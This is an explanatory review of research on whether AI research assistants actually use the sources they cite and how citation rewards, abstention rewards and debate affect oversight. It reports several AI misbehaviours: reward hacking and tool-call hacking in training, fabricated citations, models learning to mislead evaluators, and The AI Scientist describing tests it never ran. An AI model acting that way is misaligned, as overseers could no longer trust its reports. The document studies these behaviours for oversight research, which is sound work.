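Whether the system relied on the page it cites hardly matters to a reader checking one fact, who can see that the page supports the claim. It matters much more to an overseer who takes good citations as a sign of a sound method. Suppose a report on drug X contains 50 claims, and the overseer checks ten and finds all ten supported. If the system wrote those ten from what it read, the overseer has some reason to expect that it read carefully for the other 40. If it wrote them from memory and then found pages to match, the ten successes mostly show that its memory is good on well-documented points, and its claims about a trial published last month could be much less reliable.

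Researchers test whether a system relied on a document by adding words to it, removing passages or altering a fact, and then checking whether the answer or its citations change.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They gave it questions from real users, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited one passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A model that cites passages for their content should not cite one just because the phrase was added to its end.

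The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often the model cited a document for a phrase that had been added to it. Ordinary documents don't have such phrases added, so the share of unfaithful citations in normal use could be quite different.

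Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that the original lacked, which used the same documents without the planted words. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these documents somewhere in its answer every time, because the researchers had picked documents that it cited. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, so that high rate is not evidence that the words caused the citations.

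Khan and Bhuyan therefore counted only citations attached to the claim they had taken the words from. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to a previously uncited document for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13%. On a fourth set, based on other web text, it did so for 25 of 864, or 3%. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

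This shows that a few matching words can determine which document a model cites. It does not show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have read it in the article about Ledger both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the cartoon summary, because the planted words were there. They did not check by hand how often each reading applies.

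They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the test could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, whereas in training they had searched for themselves.

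### Removing parts of the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set aside the citations that a model writes and measure which parts of its reading matter affect a given statement. Their method has four steps:

1. Split everything the model read into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the parts and calculate how likely the model is to produce the same statement from what remains.
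3. Repeat this with other random selections, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the effect of keeping or removing each part. The weight of a part is its estimated influence.

The linear model predicts the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because its output can be any number, while a probability p must lie between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure also pushes most weights to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

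Suppose a model has written that drug X cut relapses by 30% after reading three passages. A is from Smith 2021, B is from a news article about the trial, and C is a price list. These are invented results for four of the possible selections:

| Passages kept | Probability of the same statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 88% | 2 |
| A and C | 73% | 1 |
| B and C | 27% | −1 |
| C only | 12% | −2 |

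If removing C never makes a difference, this formula fits the results:

log-odds = −2 + 3A + 1B + 0C

Each letter is 1 if the passage is kept and 0 if it is not. Smith 2021 has the most influence, the news article has some and the price list has none. (The real procedure would shrink the weights slightly.)

Removing several passages at once helps when two of them, A and B, contain the same fact. Suppose the statement has log-odds of 2 if the model's input includes A, B or both, and −2 if it includes neither. If researchers removed one passage at a time, the log-odds would stay at 2 and both passages would seem irrelevant. Across all four combinations of A and B, the log-odds average 2 with A and 0 without it. The difference gives A a weight of 2, and B has the same weight.

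In one real example, a model had answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed 32 random removals to identify the two sentences that mainly accounted for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by the other methods they tried. When a model has misread something, a search for supporting text would find nothing, but ContextCite can point to the sentence that the model misread. However, ContextCite needs the model's probabilities for its own words, which developers of closed frontier models do not generally provide.

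### What the model knew and what it used

When ContextCite removes a passage, the model still has what it learned in training. If that includes Smith's result, the model may be almost as likely to write "30%" without passage A as with it. A would then have a small weight even if the model took the figure from A when it wrote the original answer. A small weight therefore shows that the model did not need the passage, but it may still have used it.

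Altering the fact in the passage makes it conflict with the model's memory, so the model's claim can match only one of them. *Cited but Unused* applied this test to six open models, mostly on questions answerable from Wikipedia. The share of testable claims that matched the model's memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

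The researchers also tried to identify the claims from memory without altering anything. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, ContextCite rated the claim from memory as more suspect 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This test included only 35 claims from memory, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 61%. Still, the method can be expected to struggle, because removing a passage takes away one source of the answer without offering a competing answer. A model that has also memorized the fact can still write the same thing.

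An entailment classifier, which checks whether the cited passage supports a claim, also could not distinguish claims based on the source from claims made from memory. The paper argues that no check of support could, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is right for ordinary use, where the passage and the memory usually match. But it does not explain this result, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage. None of the 35 claims from memory had a cited passage that contained its value. A competent checker should have rejected them all, so the experiment mainly shows that the classifier was weak.

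Altering a fact to test whether a model relies on its source can also change how the model treats that source. When the researchers shifted dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept to its memory for 4.6% of claims, compared with 16.3% when they shifted dates by 120 to 200 years. A model that would take a date from an ordinary page may reject one that is obviously wrong. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the altered value, gave the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed mistaken. An overseer would want a research assistant to do this, so always following the source is not the right target.

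Small editing oversights can also distort the results. The researchers first changed the facts in the passages but not in their titles, so a model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a title above a text that gave the year as 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

The hardest cases are those where the model already knows the fact stated in the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it followed the altered passage for 191 of those, so the passage could override the model's memory. But in the original run the passage and the model's memory agreed, and either could have produced the answer. The result is equally ambiguous when a model still gives the answer it remembers after the change, because it may have relied on the original passage and rejected the altered one as implausible. *Cited but Unused* does not solve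 the problem of separating what a model knew from what it used.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers have to look inside a model to tell whether it used a document. The paper looks for the components involved in citing and manipulates them to add missing citations or suppress spurious ones. This approach needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial research assistants do not have.

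### Proof-of-Use

Developers could also train agents to depend on what they retrieve. *PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes tool-call hacking, in which an agent learns to make searches that help it earn rewards without really using the results. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on the training measure while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. The paper describes two symptoms, which are using one tool for almost everything and making searches that have no effect on the agent's reasoning. One agent that Ma and colleagues trained with rewards for format and correct answers made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool for opening and reading pages.

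Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, requires the agent to state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, which ones it is citing. During training, a program selects one such step, changes the results and measures how the probability of "helpful" moves. If the agent had judged the results helpful, the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic. If it had judged them unhelpful, the program replaces one result with an invented passage that looks relevant. With q as the probability of "helpful" before the change and q′ as the probability after it, the reward is:

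reward = q − q′ if the agent had judged the results helpful

reward = q′ − q if the agent had judged them unhelpful

An agent whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when its evidence is removed receives 0.7, while one whose confidence stays at 0.9 receives 0. The full reward also includes scores for valid citations and for the answer.

As graded by a model, the trained agent was 1.8 to 10.6 percentage points more accurate than the best competing system on all seven sets of questions. Adding an irrelevant tool also reduced its accuracy less. Its score on one set of biomedical questions fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while one competitor's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

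These results measure accuracy and choice of tools, and there is much less evidence on reliance. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". The rival agent continued as though it had found what it needed, while their own agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They report that this contrast held across questions, but give only one example and no rate.

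The reward also tests the agent's verdict on the search results, not its answer. An agent could learn to recognise irrelevant text, lower its confidence and still answer from memory. Rewarding the agent for becoming more confident in the invented passages, which need not be true, could also teach it to trust anything that looks relevant.

### Does reliance matter if the claim is supported?

Once somebody has checked a claim against its source, it doesn't matter whether the system relied on that source. Scientists often remember a result and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody rejects their papers for it. If Smith 2021 reports a 30% reduction, the claim about Smith's result is just as well supported whether the system read the paper before or after writing the claim. An overseer with limited time should therefore check whether the source supports the claim before checking whether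 the system relied on it.

Checking whether each source supports its claim gives less assurance about a whole report than about a single claim. A system that starts with an answer and looks for a page that agrees will often find one, even when most of the evidence contradicts it. Each citation would pass the check, although the search never tested the answer. The system's memory can also be out of date. If a model learned about drug X before the two larger trials of 2023, it could retrieve those trials and still recommend the drug from memory, citing Smith 2021.

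The objection fails when an overseer uses citations to judge steps that nobody can check. No source settles whether drug X should be first-line treatment, so the overseer has to trust how the system weighed the evidence. Citations are a reason for that trust only if the system used the sources to reach its conclusion. A system's written account of its research can differ from what it did. Rasheed and colleagues report that The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, planned to test several settings of a procedure, changed its code so that it effectively tested only one, and still described the broader test in its paper.

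Overseers who control what a system reads could apply the same interventions to its conclusions, for example by replacing Smith's result with a finding of no difference and checking whether the recommendation changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) similarly replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), researchers hid the part of an image that an agent had used as evidence, and its predictions became less accurate across 77 cases. Such a test can show that a recommendation does not depend on the evidence at all, but not that the system gives the evidence the right weight, since a system that reverses its advice after one small trial would also pass.

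## What happens when models are trained to cite well

Once a program can score how well a report's sources support its claims, developers can train a model to raise that score. The model may learn to raise it in ways that don't help the reader. Gao and colleagues inflated an automatic score just by using it to pick the highest-scoring of four answers. Training optimizes the score far more strongly, because it changes the model itself over thousands of steps.

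### The citation reward in DR Tulu

DR Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, which Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained by reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model searches and writes eight reports. A reward scores each report, and training then makes the model more likely to write reports like the ones that beat the group's average. The main reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model writes for each question and revises as training proceeds. Smaller rewards cover format, citations and the number of searches, up to three. (An agent can earn the search reward without using what it finds, which is the behaviour that Proof-of-Use tries to prevent.)

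The citation reward works as follows:

1. Split the report into claims and record which sources each claim cites.
2. Calculate V, the share of the cited identifiers that match an extract the search tools returned.
3. Give each claim a recall score, r. If the claim has citations, a model judge reads the cited extracts together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If it has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
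4. Give each claim a precision score, p, which is 1 if the cited extracts are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without citations gets 1.
5. Combine the two scores as f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0.

The reward is then:

citation reward = 0.6 × (average f over all claims) + 0.4 × V

V detects invented identifiers, and f accounts for whether the source supports the claim. Because f is 0 if either score is 0, a relevant source that doesn't support the claim gets a 0.

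In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted this reward for another 8-billion-parameter agent. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but replaced V with a score that also depends on how evenly the citations are spread through the report and how many different sources it cites, up to six. A flawless report that needs only two sources therefore scores at most about 0.95.

### Copying, inference and padding

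Suppose a report on drug X consists of ten sentences copied from its sources, each cited correctly. A second report has eight such sentences and two uncited conclusions that the writer drew from them. The table shows how DR Tulu's formula scores these reports and two variations on the second if the judge decides that both conclusions need a source.

| Report | Average f | V | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
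| Ten copied sentences with citations | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Eight copied sentences, two uncited conclusions | 0.80 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The same, with a partly supporting source cited for each conclusion | 0.93 | 1 | 0.96 |
| The same eight sentences, conclusions deleted | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The model can recover all of the lost reward by deleting its reasoning, or two-thirds of it by citing a source that only partly supports each conclusion. Citing weak sources is worse for an overseer, because a missing citation would have shown that the conclusion was the model's own.

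A more lenient judge would remove the penalty. Zhu and colleagues write that a "reasoning step" needs no citation, but their instructions to the judge exempt only introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of cited claims, and explicitly require a source for comparisons. A judge that followed these instructions would probably penalise "drug X prevents more relapses than drug Y" even if the report had cited a trial of each drug and explained the inference. It might also penalise "no trial has compared the two drugs", a useful warning that may have no source to cite.

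The citation reward is only part of the total, which limits the damage. In DeepRubric it has a weight of 0.2, so the two uncited conclusions lower the total reward by 0.12 × 0.2, or 0.024. The rubric has a weight of 0.5 and an average of seven criteria, about 42% of which test reasoning, such as a comparison or a synthesis. If the criteria have equal weight, fully meeting one adds about 0.07. Including a conclusion that meets a criterion therefore raises the total reward even without a citation, and citing it raises the reward a little more. The reward discourages only the reasoning that no criterion covers, which in open-ended research may be the most valuable part.

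Copying is also safer than paraphrasing. DeepRubric's instructions to the judge describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the matching parts of the source, so a faithful paraphrase risks a lower mark. Shao and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their rubric writer sees several of the model's reports at once and can add a criterion that penalises a bad habit the reports share. Shao and colleagues include verbatim copying among their examples of such habits.

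The formula can also miss irrelevant citations, because the judge reads all of a claim's sources together. A claim with one good source and five irrelevant ones can still get full marks for recall and precision, as long as all six are real search results. The definition of precision that Gao and colleagues introduced would count the five extra citations as irrelevant. DeepRubric's bonus for citing up to six sources could encourage a little padding.

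### What the rewards did to the reports

Both agents cited much better after reinforcement learning. The table shows their percentage scores just before this training, when they had only been trained to imitate sample research sessions, and at the end of it. The first three rows are from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. The last two are overall scores on other benchmarks of long reports.

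| Measure | DR Tulu before | DR Tulu after | DeepRubric before | DeepRubric after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| Required content covered | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 45.4 | 38.0 | 43.6 |

DR Tulu's gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting one judge's quirks, because GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports during training and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the benchmark. But both judges are language models applying similar definitions of support, so a weakness they share would inflate both scores. Higher precision could also come from staying closer to the wording of the sources, and these measures can't distinguish this from more careful research.

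The citation reward does not seem to have caused the improvement in the answers. Shao and colleagues trained a model with the reward for 650 steps, then continued to step 1,300 both with and without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without. On ScholarQA-CS2, where citation precision and recall make up half the score, the results were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without. The model therefore kept citing well for at least 650 steps after the reward stopped. Because both versions had the reward for the first 650 steps, the comparison doesn't show what would happen to a model that never had it.

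Over a longer period, the model's citations got worse. In the main run, the team switched the citation reward off at step 650 because the score had levelled off and the judging was slow. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. Zhu and colleagues' figures for two intermediate versions of DR Tulu are consistent with this. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, citation recall fell from 76.1% to 73.7% and precision from 90.6% to 88.6%, while the average over three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 68.2. Differences of two points on 100 questions could be chance, but the team evidently saw enough of a decline to resume the slow judging. An overseer shouldn't assume that a model that has learned to cite well will keep doing so when it is later trained for something else.

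Good citations also did not guarantee correct answers. Shao and colleagues tested their agent, DR Tulu, on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, based on facts that experts had agreed on. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with web search, recovered more of those facts than DR Tulu, although DR Tulu was competitive on the share of cited claims that the sources supported. The support check was lenient when only a source's title was available, because the judge had instructions to accept the source if its title suggested that the paper was relevant.

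Rubrics can miss false statements too. For each of 750 questions, Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts in a report with plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong date or name. Rubrics they built from retrieved evidence failed to score the original above the altered version in 46 cases (6%). Rubrics a model wrote from the question and a quick search failed in 99 (13%). In those cases, training on the rubric would not have rewarded a model for getting the facts right.

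One way to avoid a judge's blind spots is to reward something that a program can check exactly. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) masked a citation in a passage from a computer-science paper and had a 4-billion-parameter model search for the missing work. The model received a reward of 1 if it chose the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. Training on only 350 passages raised its accuracy on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. The model can't earn this reward by copying or padding, and it can't invent a reference because it has to choose from papers it has retrieved.

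The drawback is that the task is much narrower. The reward depends on whether the model found the author's source, not on whether the source supports the claim. If the author cited the wrong paper, the model has to repeat the mistake, and it gets no reward for finding an equally good alternative. Training also did not close the gap with a more capable model, Gemma 4 31B, which reached 72.0% on the same test without this training.

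### Are fabricated citations a form of reward hacking?

Ordinary chatbot training may unintentionally reward citations. If raters like answers that look well sourced and do not look up the references, an invented reference earns as much reward as a real one. In a precedent from 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback had learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) calls this the closest earlier result to a study of fabricated citations.

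Researchers have since found related behaviour in newer models. Naboulsi describes an audit in which Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where frontier models reached the right answer to a science problem by an invalid shortcut, such as trying out possible answers. The share of such cases rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed.

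Naboulsi tested the idea on citations, and registered the predictions and the analysis before running any models. The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third asked about well-known works and a third about real but obscure ones. The rest had no correct citation, so any reference a model gave would be fabricated.

Twelve open models answered the questions without a search tool. They were three models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each at four stages of development. The first stage was the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The other three were successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Each model answered every question under four prompts:

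- the question alone
- a request for at least two academic citations
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up the citations in five databases, and a language model with web search examined those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

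When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of fabricated answers from post-trained models rose from 34% to 74%. In base models, it fell from 9% to 0.8%. Asking for a long answer raised the post-trained models' rate only to about 45%, so most of the increase came from asking for citations, not from longer answers. The increase appeared in all three subject areas.

Base models' rate of fabricated answers fell when the prompt asked for sources because they mostly stopped citing, not because they were more careful. Depending on the model, only 5% to 21% of their answers contained any citation, compared with 55% to 84% for post-trained models. The rate did not fall for every base model. Naboulsi later added three models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate of fabricated answers rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

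The size of the main effect depends on a correction. Only 12 of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed were sound when checked by hand, so Naboulsi had 6,852 of the confirmed citations judged again. Under the original plan, without this correction, the rate in post-trained models rose from 32% to 57%, a large increase but much smaller than the corrected one.

The prediction that would have pointed most clearly to reward hacking failed. A model can't name the right work when the work is obscure or doesn't exist, so if lack of knowledge were the whole explanation, it should behave similarly in both cases. Naboulsi expected the incentive to fabricate to be greatest for obscure works, and so predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about them during post-training. It rose from 5% to 57% on those questions, but not significantly faster than on questions about well-known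 works. The odds ratio comparing the two slopes was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means equally steep.

With only 12 models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so the failure to detect one could have been bad luck. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, but the estimate moved in the wrong direction, to 0.93.

The timing is also hard to explain by reward hacking. Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, when the odds of a fabricated answer reached ten times those of the base model, and the odds then levelled off at about 17 times after the second stage. In the first stage, a model imitates sample answers and receives no reward that it could hack, although the people or models that wrote those answers may have tailored them to please raters.

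Naboulsi's simpler rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model told to cite two papers, with no way to look any up, will produce two references whether or not it knows any. Controlling for length does not rule this out. The scoring also contributes, because an answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is. If 40% of a model's citations were fabricated at random, 40% of answers with one citation would count as fabricated, but 64% of answers with two would. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the 15-model analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models fell from 6.75 to 2.28.

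In a further experiment, a simple scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible, rated the fully post-trained version of OLMo 2 above its base version in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, it did so in only 52%. A rater who rewards citations without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, because those models cite more and not because their references look more convincing.

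In the other, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation from new questions, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time. A classifier trained to separate true from false statements in general did no better than chance. The model's internal activity therefore differs between real and fabricated citations, which might help a developer detect the fabricated ones, but this doesn't show that the model knows which they are.

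Naboulsi concludes that the answer is "possibly, but not proven", which fits the evidence but may slightly overstate the case for the hypothesis. Proving it would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on fabrication. The DR Tulu comparison did change a citation reward partway through training, but that reward already penalised invented identifiers, so the comparison can't settle the question.

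The measurements have weaknesses too. Naboulsi was the only person to label citations by hand. In a check of 150 citations, the automated process found 78% of the fabrications. Partway through the study, the model that judged the citations began to label more of them as fabricated, for unclear reasons. The change did not detectably favour one prompt over another, so it is more likely to have distorted the overall rates than the comparison between prompts. The results apply to fairly small open models citing from memory, and may not hold for frontier models or for research assistants that search.

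### Rewarding a model for not answering

A research assistant that finds no good source should say so, but the usual rewards give it little reason to. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Naboulsi credits Kalai and colleagues (2025) with the general argument that models keep guessing because standard training and tests reward it. Permitting uncertainty in the prompt changes how models respond. In the study of fabricated citations, 68% of answers to the plain question contained a citation, compared with 32% when the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong reference. In the audit by Ren and colleagues, prompts that allowed frontier models to abstain raised their abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%.

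Developers could instead reward models for abstaining. If a model earns a fixed reward *a* for abstaining, it does better to abstain whenever its probability of answering correctly is less than *a*. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried this on search agents built from a 7-billion-parameter model. When they set *a* to 0.05 and used no preliminary training, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. They attribute this to refusing being much easier than searching in several steps. An agent that almost always refuses also has few chances to discover that answering earns more reward.

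A fixed reward for abstaining worked less badly when the agent had first learned to search from sample sessions. With the reward set to 0.4, 71% of the answers the agent gave were right, compared with 56% when abstaining earned nothing. But it abstained on a third of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55% to 47%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on the question. They estimated p for each training question by running an earlier version of the agent on it, and set the basic reward for abstaining to:

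a = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. If p is 0.3 and γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average, so the agent should abstain. If γ is 0.2, abstaining earns only about 0.21, so the agent should answer, as it should whenever its chance of being right is better than about one in four. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

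With γ at 0.2 and preliminary training, the agent's results on three sets of Wikipedia questions were equivalent to the following for every 1,000 questions:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Adjusted to each question | 529 | 279 | 192 |

The agent gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones, a trade-off that most people who rely on a research assistant would probably accept. But the method needs questions with known answers, both to reward the agent and to estimate p. A question such as whether drug X should be first-line treatment has no answer key from which to calculate the reward or p.

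## Whether citations help people judge AI research

Checking citations contributes to oversight only if it helps the overseer accept more correct conclusions and reject more incorrect ones. Researchers have tested related kinds of help on exam questions, short stories and disputed medical claims, but apparently not on full research reports. In the closest experiments, people judge an answer using evidence they can only partly check.

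### What people add to an unreliable assistant

In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who used the chat assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided. On the exam questions, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 57% when the researchers asked it directly and 66% with their best prompting method, while people who used it scored 75%. On the questions about stories, the figures were 59%, 67% and 77%. Four participants answered 100 questions on each task.

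The participants learned to trust the model's statements of fact more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. They asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they could often check even a paraphrase by searching the text for an unusual word from the paraphrase.

Having a text to check against may also have helped participants know when they were right. Calibration error measures the average gap between how confident people are and how often they are correct. With the assistant, it fell from 17 to 7 points on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions, where participants had no text to consult. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a checkable source helps.

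In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Each question had four options, so by a rough calculation, people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others would score about 57% alone, as the participants did. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they were unsure, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or 75%, which matches the participants' actual score with the assistant.

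The same calculation gives 72% for the stories, below the 77% that participants achieved, so participants may have contributed more where they had a text to search. But a five-point difference among four people is weak evidence. The calculation also overstates how well deferring to the model would work, because a model is probably less accurate on the questions that people find hard.

The transcripts offer some support for Recchia's explanation. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 5.6 messages before giving a wrong answer and 4.5 before giving a right one, and a replication found a larger difference. The stories showed no such pattern. Hard questions take longer, so these figures don't show that questioning the model made people less accurate. Still, if the gains came from combining what the people knew with what the model knew, they will shrink as models come to know everything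 their overseers know.

### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on which few participants would have relevant knowledge. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and other areas of medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

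In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. They couldn't consult anything else. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

The second study allowed much more checking. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI answer.

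| Study | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Before using the model | 55% |
| First | After a conversation with the model | 69% |
| First | After a conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second | Online research only | 73% |
| Second | AI answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | AI answer, online research and suggested points to check | 73% |
| Both | Always accepting the model's answer | 75% |

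No group did better than a policy of always agreeing with the model. In the first study, participants as a whole did significantly worse than that policy. The second study's result is more worrying for anyone who relies on citations, because its participants could search the whole web and had plenty of time. Two of the ten people who worked without an AI answer scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, so at least some people could find the right answers online. But two others scored 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answer lowered people's scores.

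After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. This suggests they were misled by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever participants found support for any of the model's claims, they became more confident in its conclusion. Similarly, a reader who confirms that Smith 2021 reports a 30% reduction could become more confident that drug X should be first-line treatment.

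Paying for correct answers did not remove the bias. Some participants in the second study could earn an extra $15 for each of 45 questions they answered correctly, and they also became more confident in wrong answers. The suggested points to check did not improve accuracy either. Experts judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped.

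In the first study, people who saw arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed that the model had contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that was consistently wrong, or deliberately deceptive, would give people fewer chances to find the right answer in these ways.

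Both studies used old models and questions with only two possible answers. The published version of *Confirmation bias* cautions that the null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". But the results show that giving people time and sources is not enough to make them good overseers.

### Debates with verified quotations

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, reasoning that it should be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Several experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers usually assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't do well by always agreeing.

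*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. The advisers had the full text and could quote short extracts. Software highlighted the genuine quotations, so the judges knew those words were in the story. Most of the debaters belonged to a university debating team, and the researchers also tried GPT-4 as a debater.

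In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only models as advisers, but both people and models as judges. To make the advisers more persuasive, they generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model choose the most convincing. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only the verified ones.

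| Study | Advisers | Judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

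Debate helped in three of the four comparisons. It made no detectable difference when GPT-4 argued in the 2023 study, partly because GPT-4 was a poor debater. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also less convincing than people when defending a wrong answer in consultancy. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 did this and 60% of the time when a person did.

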